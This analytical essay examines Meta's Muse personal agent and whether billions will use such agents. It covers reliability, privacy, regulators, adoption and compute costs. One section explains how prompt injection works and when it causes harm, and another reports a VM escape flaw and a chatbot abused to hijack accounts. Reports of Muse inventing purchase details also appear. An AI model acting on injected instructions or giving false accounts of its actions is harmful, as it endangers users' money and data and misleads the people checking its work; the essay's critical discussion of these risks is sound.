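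### What dissatisfied shareholders can do

Shareholders who dislike the plan cannot vote it down, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Meta's ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each, while its Class B shares, nearly all of which he owns, carry ten. INDmoney estimated that the after-hours fall reduced his wealth by about $15 billion, which implies that he holds about 13% of the company. At ten votes each, his 13 of every 100 shares would carry 130 votes, compared with 87 for the rest, giving him about 60% of the total.

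Other shareholders can put forward proposals and vote against directors, but Zuckerberg can outvote them all. He can therefore ignore activist investors, who buy shares and campaign to replace the board. At most companies, a chief executive who spent the entire cash flow on an unproven product would have to worry about them. Zuckerberg's control makes his five-year horizon more believable, since other shareholders can't stop the project after two bad years, but it also removes a check that might save them money if he is wrong.

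Shareholders can still sell, and a low share price matters more to Meta now than when it paid for everything from its own cash. It pays employees partly in shares, and it may sell the new non-voting shares from January 2027. To raise $50 billion, Meta would have to issue about 93 million shares at $539 each, but only about 67 million at $746.61. Zuckerberg would keep his majority of the votes either way, but at the lower price he and every other shareholder would give up more of the company to pay for the same data centers.

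## Whether people can trust an agent with their money, health and messages

A personal agent can't do much for people who won't let it into their accounts, and critics expect many to refuse. The Next Web argued in July that an agent that reliably handles people's money and data is far harder to build than a chatbot, and that "trust is not something a demo can manufacture". When Muse came out, the Associated Press ended its report (carried by ABC News) by asking whether people would use it.

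The critics doubt that agents are reliable enough, can resist attackers, or will keep people's secrets and serve their interests. Unreliable or insecure agents would be a problem for every company that makes them. Doubts about privacy and loyalty apply more to Meta, because of its advertising business and its past. They threaten Meta's return on its spending more than they threaten Zuckerberg's forecast, which would still come true if people chose another company's agent.

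### Reliability

An agent books a trip in small steps, such as opening a page, reading the dates, choosing a fare and typing a name. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure spoils the whole task, the chance of getting through 20 steps is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%. Nearly one booking in five would go wrong.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
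| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

These figures understate how often an agent succeeds if it checks its own work. Before paying, for example, it can recheck the booking page and correct a wrong date. If it catches 90% of its errors and retries those steps once, about 0.11% of steps still fail, and the 20-step task succeeds about 98% of the time.

But a retry helps only if the second attempt is likely to go better. An agent that reads "03/04" as 4 March when the hotel means 3 April will probably read it the same way again. If half of the retries fail for reasons like this, the success rate drops to about 90%. An agent also can't undo some steps, such as sending an email, even if a check finds the mistake.

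Muse asks for the user's approval before it sends an email or makes a payment. These are sensible places to stop because the user knows what she wanted and doesn't share the model's misreadings. But she is a good check only if Muse's account of what it is about to do or has done is accurate. In November, the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) described internal posts in which Meta employees reported problems with Muse, including made-up information about purchases.

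An invented detail can be worse than a failed step. If Muse reports that it can't order a birthday present, the user can go to a shop, but if it wrongly reports that the present will arrive on Friday, she may not find out until then. Muse's log of its actions could help her catch the error sooner, but few people will read a log after each errand, and an agent that needs that much supervision saves little time.

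Meta called the problems isolated incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*). That may well be accurate, because most of the errands that reviewers gave Muse went well, and employees are more likely to post about a strange failure than about a successful grocery order. The posts therefore show that these failures happen, but they provide very little information about how often.

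Even rare failures would be a problem for an agent with billions of users. If 2 billion people each gave an agent one task a day, and one task in a million ended in serious harm, such as a large payment to the wrong person, there would be 2,000 serious cases a day. At Muse's size in late October, the same rate would produce about ten a day. Meta will have to make Muse much safer per task as it grows to keep the number of serious cases steady.

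Sheasha expected Muse's mistakes to be "much less frequent" and to "cause much less damage" because of those safeguards. Reducing the damage may be more realistic. Meta (2026) said at launch that Link, the digital wallet Muse uses, offers no-fee returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases, so a user who gets the wrong size of boots can mail them back. No such remedy exists for a tactless message to her employer or a bad suggestion about her medication. People will probably trust agents with shopping well before they trust them with health or relationships, because shops already have ways to reverse mistakes.

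Earlier in 2026, before he made the forecast, Zuckerberg admitted that Meta's work on agents was going more slowly than he had hoped, according to The Next Web.

### Prompt injection and other attacks

Agents make some errors by accident, but attackers also look for ways to make them fail. One way is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads. It works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Ordinary software keeps commands separate from data, so a music player does not treat a song's lyrics as commands. A language model relies on its training to tell which text to follow, and a cleverly worded page can make it follow an attacker's instructions.

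The attack can do serious harm only if the agent reads text from strangers, has access to something private, and can send information out. An agent that can read and send email meets all three conditions, because anyone can write to the inbox and it is full of private messages.

A company can prevent the harm completely by removing one of the conditions, for example by letting the agent read email but never send it, but this makes the agent much less useful. Meta lets each user decide whether to grant full access, and relies on other defenses when they do.

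Sheasha wrote that, as one defense, Meta trained the model with "inherent awareness of prompt injection", and that outside researchers attacked Muse in a private bug bounty program before launch. Meta also tests its models for this weakness when they act as agents, and covers such attacks in its safety report on Muse Spark and its evaluation of Muse Spark 1.1.

A defense that works well against accidents can be poor against a determined attacker. Suppose it blocks 99% of injected instructions. An attacker trying different wordings has an even chance of getting at least one through in 69 attempts. An attacker who sends one email to each of 10 million users would get about 100,000 past the defense. Meta could notice such a campaign and stop it early, and Sentinel, the program that controls what Muse sends to the internet, might still block the resulting actions. But these odds are why Sheasha's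 team assumed that some attacks on the model would succeed.

Meta offers as much as $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user, which suggests the company thinks a successful attack is hard. The offer would be expensive if any competent researcher could find one in an afternoon. But this is weak evidence, because Meta decides how much each report is worth, and a criminal with a working attack might earn more by using it.

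Muse had a different kind of security flaw just before its release. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that the flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. A virtual machine escape breaks through the barrier that separates users from one another and from Meta's own systems. Meta fixed the flaw before launch, but finding such a basic problem so late suggests that the schedule was tight.

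The clearest case of real harm involves another Meta product, an AI support chatbot that hackers used to take over Instagram accounts. Meta reported 20,225 hijacked accounts in a notice filed with the state of Maine, according to The Executive Brief's *Meta says a bug in its AI chatbot helped hijack 20,225 Instagram*. The attackers requested password resets through the chatbot and bypassed two-factor authentication, which normally requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

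Meta said the chatbot had worked as intended and that separate code had failed to check the email addresses used for resets. This was not prompt injection, a distinction that matters to engineers but not much to somebody who has lost an account. The account holders didn't have to use the chatbot to be harmed by it, so people who refuse to have an agent can still be harmed when a company gives one power over their accounts.

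### Privacy

A personal agent needs more data about its user than a social network does. SiliconANGLE pointed out that Muse needs connections to email, calendars, finances, health and fitness data and smart home apps, which is far more than Facebook and Instagram can access. Meta's glasses could add to that data. Fortune (2026) described Zuckerberg's plan to let people use their agents through the glasses, and said the service could reportedly gather "continuous audio" and take photos "every few seconds".

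Meta's employees found that Muse could see more than they expected. In *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*, Ma (2026) recounts one employee's report that Muse sent her personal phone a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Muse probably did not have to break Signal's encryption, which protects a message while it travels between devices. The message has to be readable when it arrives, and software with enough access to the device can then read it too.

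A reminder to reply to one's sister is the kind of help Zuckerberg promised, but it took even someone who worked at Meta aback. A user who had knowingly given Muse access to Signal might have been grateful for it. Users have to understand what an agent can see if its help is to be welcome.

Another incident is harder to excuse. Constantin reported that Muse had posted bank balances. Paul reported that it sent some users chats that seemed to be meant for other people, and that employees feared it was mixing up conversations between accounts. One possible explanation is that the chats were real and private data crossed from one account to another, despite the separate virtual machines. Another is that Muse invented the chats, as it did the purchases, in which case they exposed nobody's private data. A user who receives such a chat can't tell which happened, and will probably assume that private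 data leaked.

The sister's message raises the question of consent from people who don't use Muse. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) is concerned with what the agent remembers about friends, family and other contacts. A user can tell Muse to forget a friend's allergy, but the friend may never learn that Muse had recorded it. Muse's notes are more worrying than a paper address book because one company stores them for all its users, and the same friend may appear in the notes of 30 people.

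Meta's reply relies partly on its launch promises about advertising and training. According to Meta's transcript of the July call, when Zuckerberg promised strong privacy for agents, he also mentioned incognito mode, which people can use on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app.

Incognito mode is good evidence that Meta is willing to build an AI product that hides conversations from the company. But it doesn't solve the problem for an agent, which has to keep information after the user closes the chat. An agent helping with a rash has to remember it the next week, find a doctor, and keep the login for the booking site. The equivalent for an agent is Muse Confidential VM, a version Meta promised by the end of 2026, in which only the user would hold the key to their data. Until it is available, people who use Muse for their health and money have less protection from Meta than people who use its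 chatbot in incognito mode.

### Divided loyalty

Encryption could stop Meta from reading the data an agent holds, but it would not determine whose interests the agent serves. In October the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, warned that the word "agent" is misleading. *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by EPIC's senior counsel Calli Schroeder, explained that people may wrongly think such software has a duty "to work in its user's best interest".

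Human agents often have a legal duty to act in their client's interest. A lawyer may not secretly take money from the other side, and a client who finds out can sue. Zuckerberg says he wants Muse to pursue its user's goals, but a company's stated intention protects users much less than a duty that courts enforce.

Meta's commission on purchases could set its interests against the user's. Suppose, using invented figures, that Muse finds the same vacuum cleaner in two shops. One charges $200 and pays Meta a 5% commission, and the other charges $195 and pays nothing. Buying from the first shop would earn Meta $10 and cost the user an extra $5. If Muse recommended that shop, she would probably never know it had seen a cheaper offer. Meta could remove most of this conflict by charging every shop the same rate and showing offers from shops that pay nothing. It would still earn more if she bought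 a vacuum cleaner than if Muse persuaded her to repair her old one.

An agent that earns commissions can still be trustworthy. Many people use insurance brokers who earn their living from commissions, and Meta has a commercial reason to be fair, since customers who catch Muse cheating can leave. But this incentive depends on customers being able to detect cheating, which would require comparing many purchases with what an independent shopper could have found. Regulators and journalists could make that comparison using test accounts.

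Critics also point to how Meta has handled conflicts between its users and its revenue. In a Reuters report on internal documents, Horwitz and Tham wrote that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Meta for running advertisements for financial scams. They also cited a British regulator's finding that Meta's products were involved in 54% of all payment-related scam losses in 2023, more than double the share of all other social platforms combined. Meta's apps are unusually large, so they would attract many scammers under any management. But Meta has told investors that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue". An agent handling people's money would face this kind of trade-off every day.

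### British regulators

Regulators in the United Kingdom began to address these questions before Muse launched there. On 16 November, four of them, including the data protection, consumer and financial regulators, published a joint letter to ministers on how companies should develop personal agents. None of the four tried to block Muse when it launched on 24 November.

Paul Arnold, the head of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that people must be able to "meaningfully understand and control" how Muse uses their data. He applied this to "the wider public" as well as to users, which matters for people who appear in someone else's inbox. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The scheme depends on Meta's cooperation, but it should let the regulator see problems sooner than if it waited for complaints. Meta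 still has to obey data protection law.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), which enforces consumer law, said Meta made its terms and conditions fairer after several weeks of talks. The regulator reasons that a company selling an agent will always know far more than its customers about how the agent works and fails. The company must therefore explain the risks when people sign up and again when they make a choice, and its terms must not contain surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

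Britain's financial regulator has had the largest effect on what Muse can do. The Financial Conduct Authority warned technology companies that it would regulate them like finance companies if their agents began to provide payment services or give something that looks like financial advice (Faisal, 2026, *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*). At launch, the British version of Muse could not read bank statements or see balances, investments or mortgage details. Meta said it would connect Muse to British banks only after talking to regulators and getting any licenses it needs.

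Personal finance was on Zuckerberg's list of what an agent would help with, so British users have a noticeably weaker product than Americans. This supports The Next Web's prediction that regulators could slow Meta down, and shows that they can do so one feature at a time, without keeping the agent out of the country. Someone in Britain who uses Muse to order groceries from Sainsbury's, one of Meta's partners there, would still count towards the billions of people in Zuckerberg's forecast.

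Faisal reported that Meta acknowledged connecting Muse to other apps was an "act of trust" and said that users are "in control at every step". The CMA recommended checking an agent's permissions regularly, and suggested that some people might start slowly and give the agent more freedom as they learn how it behaves. This is good advice, and if people follow it, early users will delegate much less to their agents than Zuckerberg described.

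### Meta's record on privacy and young people

Meta is asking for this trust after a series of failures. Fortune called a household assistant "a hard sell for a company whose core business is advertising". It noted that Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on up to 87 million users. Meta is still contesting the resulting $25 billion order in New Mexico.

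A more recent, smaller episode involved the same family of AI products. Meta launched its image generator, Muse Image, on 7 July 2026 with a feature that drew complaints about the use of people's faces without permission, and withdrew the feature three days later, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). That was a quick correction, but three days would be a long time to leave a fault in an agent, because an email or a bank balance sent to the wrong person can't be taken back.

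Meta's $18 billion settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health is also relevant to its credibility. The states' case was about whether Meta had looked after people whose attention it was selling, and a personal agent requires Meta to judge what is good for its users in far more detail. However, a settlement is not a court finding, and the claims concerned social media rather than agents.

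Meta restricts Muse to adults, which should prevent most youth-safety problems. But TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* reported warnings from AI experts and children's safety campaigners that Muse and the Muse Charm create severe risks for children and teenagers. Muse has a fuzzy, smiling mascot called Jolly. The article compared the agent to a customizable toy and the keychain to a Tamagotchi, the electronic pet of the 1990s. The design probably makes an unfamiliar technology less frightening to adults, but it is an odd choice for a product that Meta doesn't want children to use, especially since, according to Fortune, the company paused teenagers' access to its AI characters as recently as January.

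### Stated reluctance and actual behavior

In the past, distrust of Meta has not stopped people from using its products. Facebook kept growing after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and now has more than 2 billion daily users. Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for this sort of gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. Anyone predicting that agents will fail because people say they are worried would need a reason to think those worries will matter more this time.

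Meta is more likely to lose customers over distrust in the market for agents than it was in social media. People who left Facebook in 2018 lost touch with friends who stayed, but someone who refuses Muse loses only its help and can get similar help from another company's agent.

People already ask chatbots about their symptoms, debts and marriages, which suggests that many will share very private information if they get something useful in return. This is weaker evidence that they will let an agent act for them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pension chooses what to type and can ignore the answer, but connecting an agent to the pension account reveals everything in it, and the owner may find out about a bad decision only after the agent has acted.

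Only about a quarter of Muse's users so far shop with it, which is consistent with this distinction, though some of the rest may have had nothing to buy. But the average order is above $200, so a minority of early users already trust Muse with fairly large sums.

Many people were once similarly afraid to type a card number into a shopping website. They could buy online without trusting every shop because US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized charges to $50. That protection might not cover an agent's mistaken purchase, which may not count as unauthorized if the user gave the agent permission to buy.

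Meta could guarantee a refund for every purchase that Muse gets wrong. If every order were $200, one in a thousand went wrong and Meta could recover nothing, refunds would cost an average of 20 cents an order. If one in 20 went wrong, they would cost $10 an order, as much as Meta would earn from a 5% commission. People would learn more about Muse's reliability from whether Meta would offer this guarantee than from another promise that they are in control.

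## How far personal agents have spread and what reaching billions would take

Whether Zuckerberg's forecast comes true by July 2031 depends on what counts as having a personal agent. The table gives three possible tests, from easiest to hardest.

| Test | A person counts if | Someone who would count |
|---|---|---|
| Access | They have an account that includes agent features | A WhatsApp user who has an agent in her app but has never opened it |
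| Action | An agent completed at least one task for them in the past month | A man who had an agent order his groceries once |
| Ongoing work | An agent keeps working on a goal they have stated, without waiting for another request | A collector whose agent looks for bargains twice a day |

Only the ongoing-work test matches what Zuckerberg described, an agent that understands a person's goals and works on them "24/7". But companies will find the access test easiest to report because they already count accounts.

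Suppose that in July 2031, 4 billion people pass the access test because they have a phone or messaging app that includes an agent. If 30% of them have the agent do something each month, 1.2 billion pass the action test. If 10% of the 4 billion leave it working on a goal, 400 million pass the ongoing-work test. Zuckerberg would be right by the access test and wrong by the other two. The percentages are invented, and the figures companies have published so far suggest they are too high.

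### Users of assistants and users of agents

AI assistants are already widely used. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini app passed that mark in October. Meta AI had more than 1 billion monthly users in October 2025, according to a summary of that month's earnings call, *Meta Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. Zuckerberg has not given a new total since, but he said in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that engagement per person with Meta AI had more than doubled since April.

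The Chinese figures are older and may understate current use. The research firm QuestMobile counted about 172 million monthly users for ByteDance's Doubao and 145 million for DeepSeek in September 2025. Alibaba said in January 2026 that its Qwen app had passed 100 million.

| Product | Latest count | Published number of people who delegate actions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week, September 2026 | Over 35 million a week use ChatGPT Work or Codex |
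| Gemini app | Over 1 billion a month, October 2026 | None |
| Meta AI | Over 1 billion a month, October 2025 | None |
| Doubao | About 172 million a month, September 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek | About 145 million a month, September 2025 | None |
| Qwen | Over 100 million a month, January 2026 | None, though Alibaba has reported orders |
| Muse | Over 10 million set-ups, October 2026 | Over a quarter of users shop with it |

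Adding up the counts would not give the number of people who use an assistant, because many people use several. Someone who uses ChatGPT, Gemini on an Android phone and Meta AI in WhatsApp appears in the table three times.

Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported OpenAI's figure that more than 35 million people a week use ChatGPT Work or Codex, its agents for office tasks and programming. That is about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. This percentage is a poor measure of personal agent use because it includes professional programmers, whose coding agents are not what Zuckerberg had in mind, and leaves out anyone who completes a purchase or booking in the ordinary chatbot. Even so, it suggests that the large majority of ChatGPT users only chat and do not hand work to an agent.

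Google and Meta publish no such split for Gemini and Meta AI, so nobody outside the companies can say how many of those billion users would pass the action test. Alibaba has come closest to showing delegated shopping on a mass scale. In February 2026 it reported that people had placed 120 million orders through Qwen in six days. It was handing out coupons for cheap or free drinks at the time, which may have attracted many of the customers. Each order still required only a sentence or two and a confirmation, which passes the action test but falls well short of ongoing work.

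Muse has far fewer users, but its adoption is better documented. Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, roughly 3% of the adults there, had set it up in a month and a half. His figure is credible because the research firm Sensor Tower had independently estimated 10 million American downloads in the first 40 days, a pace only 11 other apps had matched (Sizov (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*).

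About 25% of the people who have set up Muse, or some 2.5 million, use it on any given day. Zuckerberg said this was more than twice Threads' starting level, and that retention seemed to improve the longer the earliest users had the product. Those users tried an unfamiliar agent in its first weeks, so they are probably more enthusiastic than the next hundred million will be.

The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports, from internal Meta data, that a few weeks after the launch more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way. The other million or so may include people who only read the results of an ongoing task they had set earlier. They may equally be people who opened the app, looked around and left.

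A little over a quarter of Muse users shop with it, which gives a rough minimum for how many people meet the action test. That is at least a million people if Zuckerberg meant weekly users, or at least 2.5 million if he meant everyone who had set it up. The full count is higher, because others had Muse sort their email or book a table. But on any of these measures, Muse has reached well under 1% of 2 billion people.

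### The growth needed

The yearly growth rate needed to reach 2 billion users in five years is the fifth root of the ratio of 2 billion to the starting number of users, minus one.

| Starting number | Growth needed each year | Product near that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 188% | Muse |
| 35 million | 125% | ChatGPT Work and Codex together |
| 100 million | 82% | Qwen in January 2026 |
| 1 billion | 15% | ChatGPT and the Gemini app |

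Muse would have to grow slightly faster than the table suggests, because it reached 10 million only in October 2026. That leaves about four years and nine months, during which it would have to triple every year.

ChatGPT has grown that fast, but only when it was new. It had 1 million sign-ups five days after its launch in November 2022 and 100 million weekly users a year later, according to *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (Moon, 2026). It then grew by an average of about 140% a year to reach 1.2 billion by September 2026. Most of that growth came before October 2025, when it had 800 million weekly users. It grew by 50% in about a year after that.

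OpenAI also misjudged its own growth. Moon reports that the company aimed for a billion users by the end of 2025 and missed, partly because Google and Anthropic had become stronger competitors. It reached a billion at the end of July 2026, seven months late. A similar delay would hardly matter to a forecast as loose as Zuckerberg's, but OpenAI was predicting only months ahead, for a product that hundreds of millions of people already used.

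Earlier technologies took longer to reach 2 billion people. Smartphones passed 1 billion users in 2012, five years after the first iPhone, and 2 billion around 2016. WhatsApp launched in 2009, reached 1 billion in 2016 and 2 billion in 2020. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach its first billion, compared with under four for ChatGPT, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives Facebook six years, probably counting from 2006, when it opened to the general public, instead of from its start at Harvard in 2004.)

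ChatGPT spread faster partly because, by 2022, the earlier products had already led people to get smartphones and data plans and made them used to installing apps. In 2009, a new WhatsApp user often had to buy a smartphone first. Personal agents start with the same advantages, plus a billion or more people who are used to typing requests to an AI.

There are also enough people online. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 6 billion people used the internet in 2025, so 2 billion would be a third of them. Roughly 1.1 billion of them live in China, where ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's apps are not officially available. To reach 2 billion people, Western companies would together need about 40% of internet users elsewhere.

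Muse isn't yet available to most of those people. The North American and European countries where it has launched have about 900 million inhabitants in total, including children, so it couldn't reach a billion users even if every adult there signed up. To reach billions, it has to succeed in countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia, where WhatsApp is very popular but people have less to spend.

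The bottom row of the growth table shows the most likely route to 2 billion on the access test. At 15% a year, well below its recent pace, ChatGPT would pass 2 billion weekly users in the first half of 2030. That rate isn't a demanding assumption, since WhatsApp grew by about 19% a year between its first and second billion users. If OpenAI had put an always-on agent in free accounts by the time ChatGPT reached 2 billion, it alone would have fulfilled the forecast on the access test more than a year early.

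If only agents that do ongoing work count, the starting number of personal agent users is unknown but probably in the low millions. Increasing it is less a matter of finding new people than of persuading those who already use an assistant to leave it working on something. Distrust is one obstacle, and another is that many people may not have a goal they can put into words and hand over.

### What it would cost to run 2 billion agents

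The daily compute bill is the number of users times the tokens each one uses per day times the price per token. If 2 billion users each used 1 million tokens a day at $0.10 per million tokens, the bill would be $200 million a day, or $73 billion a year, which is $36.50 per user per year.

An agent can use a million tokens, more text than all of *War and Peace*, in two errands, because the model generally has to process all the text so far at each step. Suppose an errand starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and background and adds 2,000 at each of 20 steps, mostly from web pages. The model processes 10,000 tokens at the first step, 12,000 at the second and 48,000 at the last, for a total of 580,000. Much of this is repetition, and AI companies save money by storing the results of the model's work on earlier text. A typical token therefore costs an agent's maker far less than a token of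 new writing.

Changing either assumption by a factor of ten changes the bill by the same factor.

| Tokens per person per day | At $0.01 per million | At $0.10 per million | At $1 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.7 billion a year | $7.3 billion | $73 billion |
| 1 million | $7.3 billion | $73 billion | $730 billion |
| 10 million | $73 billion | $730 billion | $7.3 trillion |

The published allowance for Muse's $20 monthly plan works out at about 71 million tokens a day, at just under one cent per million tokens. If 2 billion people each had that plan and used all of it, they would pay a total of $480 billion a year. If they each used only 1 million tokens a day at the same price per token, the total would be less than $7 billion a year, or $3.37 per person.

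Neither figure is a good estimate of the cost. The first assumes that everyone is an extremely heavy user. The second assumes that a price of under one cent per million tokens covers Meta's costs, which is doubtful. The $73 billion lies between them and is about half of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026.

If Meta meets Zuckerberg's target of a tenfold gain in efficiency, an agent that now costs $1 a day would cost ten cents a day, which is again $36.50 a year. Two billion such agents would then cost roughly $73 billion a year.

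A tenfold improvement in a year is ambitious but plausible. At its September conference, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which is nearly as intelligent as its GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price (Ifeng's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026)). Two improvements of that size would cut the price by a factor of 25. Meta says it is working on smaller models with the intelligence of Muse Wonder, which should also lower costs. Some of the savings may not last, though, because people tend to ask more of an agent as it gets cheaper. They could, for example, have it check eBay every ten minutes instead of twice a day.

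Covering the cost would be harder in poorer countries, where Meta earns less per user. In the last quarter of 2023, when Meta last published the figure, Facebook brought in $5.52 per user in the Asia-Pacific region, or about $22 a year at that rate. Revenue has probably risen since, but $36.50 a year would still be a lot to spend on compute for each user there. Meta would have to offer a far cheaper version in those countries or subsidize the service with profits from richer ones.

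The industry would also need enough chips. Google's API was handling almost 32 billion tokens a minute in October, according to Rijo, or about 46 trillion a day. Two billion people each using 1 million tokens a day would need 2,000 trillion, 43 times as much. Google's API traffic had risen 40% in three months, and at that rate it would grow 43-fold in under three years. The comparison somewhat overstates the task, since API traffic excludes Google's own uses of its models, including the Gemini app and Search.

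The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that total capacity for running agents, across all AI chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better suited to the work. It expects growth to slow.

Going from 10 million users to 2 billion is a 200-fold increase. If personal agents kept the same share of all computing capacity and became no more efficient, the world would need 200 times as much capacity.

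| Growth in capacity each year | Years to grow 200-fold | Years to grow 20-fold, after a tenfold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 times | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 times | 5.8 | 3.3 |

At the recent growth rate estimated by Epoch AI, there would be enough capacity well before July 2031. If growth slowed to 2.5 times a year, an illustrative assumption, capacity would arrive too late without an improvement in efficiency, but comfortably in time with Zuckerberg's tenfold efficiency gain. Personal agents could also take a larger share of the chips, but their providers would have to outbid companies that use agents for programming and office work, which will often pay more.

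Meta is building capacity to serve "more than a billion people over the next few years", about half of the two billion that "billions" requires at minimum. Eastmoney noted that Muse uses a lot of compute and that it had not yet launched worldwide. A shortage of compute would be a good reason to launch in one region at a time.

OpenAI offers its own round-the-clock agent, Dots, only to some of its paying customers. Ifeng complained in the headline of *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026) that the company had halved usage allowances at the same event. When compute is scarce, it makes sense to limit an agent that runs continuously to people who will pay for it.

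The cost also explains why the access test is so much easier to pass, since an agent that nobody uses costs almost nothing to provide. If 2 billion people had an agent and only 3% of them used 1 million tokens a day, the bill at $0.10 per million tokens would be $2.2 billion a year, which Meta, Google or OpenAI could pay without help.

### Who would supply the agents

The Next Web noted that Meta could be right about agents without winning the market for them, since OpenAI, Google and many start-ups were making nearly the same promise.

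Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a similar forecast in November 2023. In *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, he wrote that within five years people would tell a device what they wanted done instead of choosing an app for each task. He expected that anyone online would be able to have a personal assistant that worked this way, but he didn't say how many people would use one. His deadline is November 2028, more than two years before Zuckerberg's.

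#### OpenAI

The closest rival to Muse is Dots, a personal agent that OpenAI introduced on 29 September, at first for subscribers to its Pro and Business Premium plans. Each agent has its own computer and browser in the cloud and keeps working when its owner isn't using it. In Ifeng's example, someone preparing a product launch learns in the evening that a competitor has released something similar. She phones her agent, asks it to rethink the pitch, and has the revised plan the next morning.

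This would pass the ongoing-work test as easily as anything Muse does, but it is an example of office work, as is much of what OpenAI announced with it. Companies can set up specialist versions for accounting, marketing and legal work. OpenAI may be aiming first at people whose employers will pay, which would leave Meta with less competition for other users for a while.

OpenAI's main advantage is its accounts, since it does not make a widely used phone operating system. At launch, 16 partners let people sign in with ChatGPT and use the allowance from their ChatGPT plan in the partner's product. If that becomes common, a person who switches from ChatGPT to Muse would also lose that login and allowance in other products. People who leave Google today have a similar problem with the websites they log in to with a Google account.

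#### Google and Apple

Google probably has the strongest position. Android runs on more than 3 billion active devices, and Google also owns Gmail, Calendar, Maps, Chrome and a digital wallet. It already stores Gmail users' messages, while Muse users have to decide whether to give Meta access to their email. Google can also reach people who never install an AI app. AI Mode in Search had more than 1 billion monthly users by July (Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*), and Rijo reports that Google will add agents to Search next and introduce ways to make money from them later.

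Google also has more advertising to lose than Meta if agents replace searches, so it may hold back more than OpenAI would.

Apple had 2.5 billion active devices in January 2026, and it controls what other companies' agents can do on them. An iPhone app can't read the screen of another app or press its buttons, and it can run in the background only under strict limits. Developers decide which of their app's functions to offer to Siri, Apple's assistant. These rules protect people from malicious software, but they also prevent an outside agent from taking over the phone. Muse avoids some of these limits by running on a computer in Meta's cloud, but it then needs a separate connection to each service.

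Apple's weakness has been its AI models. In January 2026 it agreed to use Google's Gemini technology for the next generation of Siri. The deal could let Apple offer its customers a capable agent without first building the best model itself. Google's AI would also reach people who don't own an Android phone.

#### Chinese companies

In China, the agent, the shop and the payment system can belong to one company. Alibaba has connected Qwen to Taobao for shopping, Alipay for payments and Fliggy for travel, so a person can have the agent order lunch using only Alibaba's services. Tencent's WeChat has about 1.4 billion monthly users and combines messaging, payments and small apps from millions of businesses, which makes it even better suited to an agent. If either company gave an agent to most of its customers, several hundred million more people would count toward Zuckerberg's forecast, but Meta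 would earn no revenue from their agents.

The companies that control people's accounts and payments can restrict an agent even when it is built into the phone. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a handset with a Doubao agent in its operating system. The agent read the screen and tapped on it as a person would, so it didn't need developers' cooperation to use their apps. Within days, users reported that WeChat, Alipay and Taobao were restricting its access, and ByteDance cut back what the agent could do.

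#### Limits on other companies' agents

Amazon's refusal to let Muse shop on its site follows the same logic. Meta wants other companies' shops to let its agent in, but it has used this logic itself to try to keep their assistants out of WhatsApp. From January 2026, it barred companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through WhatsApp's business service, which shut out ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Meta said the chatbots strained systems designed for businesses to talk to customers. The European Commission had opened an antitrust investigation into the policy in December 2025.

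If every large platform admits only its own agent, billions of people could still have an agent, but each agent would work well for only part of a person's life. A Google agent might handle email and travel, an Amazon agent shopping, and a Meta agent messages. This would satisfy the access test and probably the action test, but it would be a poor version of the single agent Zuckerberg described, which is supposed to know all of a person's goals.

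An open standard could prevent this. Eastmoney reports that Meta and other companies have launched an open protocol, a shared set of rules that lets agents from different makers communicate. A traveller's agent could then ask a hotel's agent about a late check-in without either company building a special connection.

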